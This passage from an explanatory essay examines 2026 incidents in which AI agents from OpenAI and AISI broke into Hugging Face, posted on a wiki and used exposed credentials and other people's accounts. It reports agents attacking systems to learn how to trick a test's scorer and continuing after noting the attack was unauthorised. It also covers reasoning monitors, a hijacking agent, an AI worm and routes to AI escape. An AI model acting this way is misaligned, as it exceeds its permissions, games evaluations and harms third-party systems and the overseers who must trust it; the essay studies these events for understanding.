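The incidents are an imperfect guide to how quickly commercial hosts would notice such agents. Few people watch an almost abandoned wiki, while a company that rents out expensive chips has more reason to know what its customers are doing. The agents also used free services or other people's accounts, so these cases don't show whether a host would notice an agent that was its paying customer for several months.

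Axios reports that OpenAI has since introduced an AI system that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring would help a developer stop agents on its own machines, but an outside host would not normally see the reasoning. Nolan also reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's newer model Astra reveals much less about possible misbehaviour.

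### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Glyn Moody argues in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that “rogue” is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but is likely to obscure what matters. Leitner similarly argues that the agents in the wiki incident did what people had created them to do, so those people and their organisations are responsible.

Much evidence supports this reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among those 198. Greenblatt found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online, and its report describes the incident as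 "not a case of a model escaping" its test environment.

The pressure of a difficult test doesn't fully explain this behaviour, though. In some of AISI's runs, agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but the attack went on. Moody doesn't dismiss the danger either, and the article's full title mentions researchers' calls to slow AI development.

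It is hard to believe that the two OpenAI cases were publicity stunts. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone had connected it with OpenAI, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until Reuters reported it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

If a rogue AI is one that nobody controls, Moody is right that these agents weren't rogue, because OpenAI and AISI could switch them off and did. So the best remedy for incidents like these is better control by the organisations that run the models, and a coalition of suppliers would add little. But the incidents are still evidence about suppliers, whatever the agents wanted. GitHub and the wiki's moderator would have had at least as much trouble recognising an AI that had really escaped. They would probably have had more, because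 the agents in the Hugging Face case only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to Greenblatt, and about half of the accounts on the wiki had names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

### Hosting that agents obtained

None of the three incidents shows an AI running on hosting it had obtained for itself. The closest case was on 26 May, when OpenAI agents used exposed credentials to set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed web traffic. The hosting they obtained ran only this relay, which needs very little computing power. In July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, but again did not move the model there. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments, which have both happened, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October.

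Another case that month came closer to an AI running on stolen computing power. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that was searching the internet for exposed AI models to hijack and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The owners of the infected servers would pay for the computing, presumably without knowing it at first. But according to *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100,000 actions"; Antipov, 2026), what appears to be the same agent was acting on an order, which makes it a criminal's tool. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) reports that researchers have also built a cheap AI worm that spreads between devices without human guidance, but that was a demonstration.

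The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no AI has done this. The wiki agents left thousands of public messages, and outsiders still took about three months to find them. An AI that rented a few servers under a company's name and paid its bills would leave far less to find.
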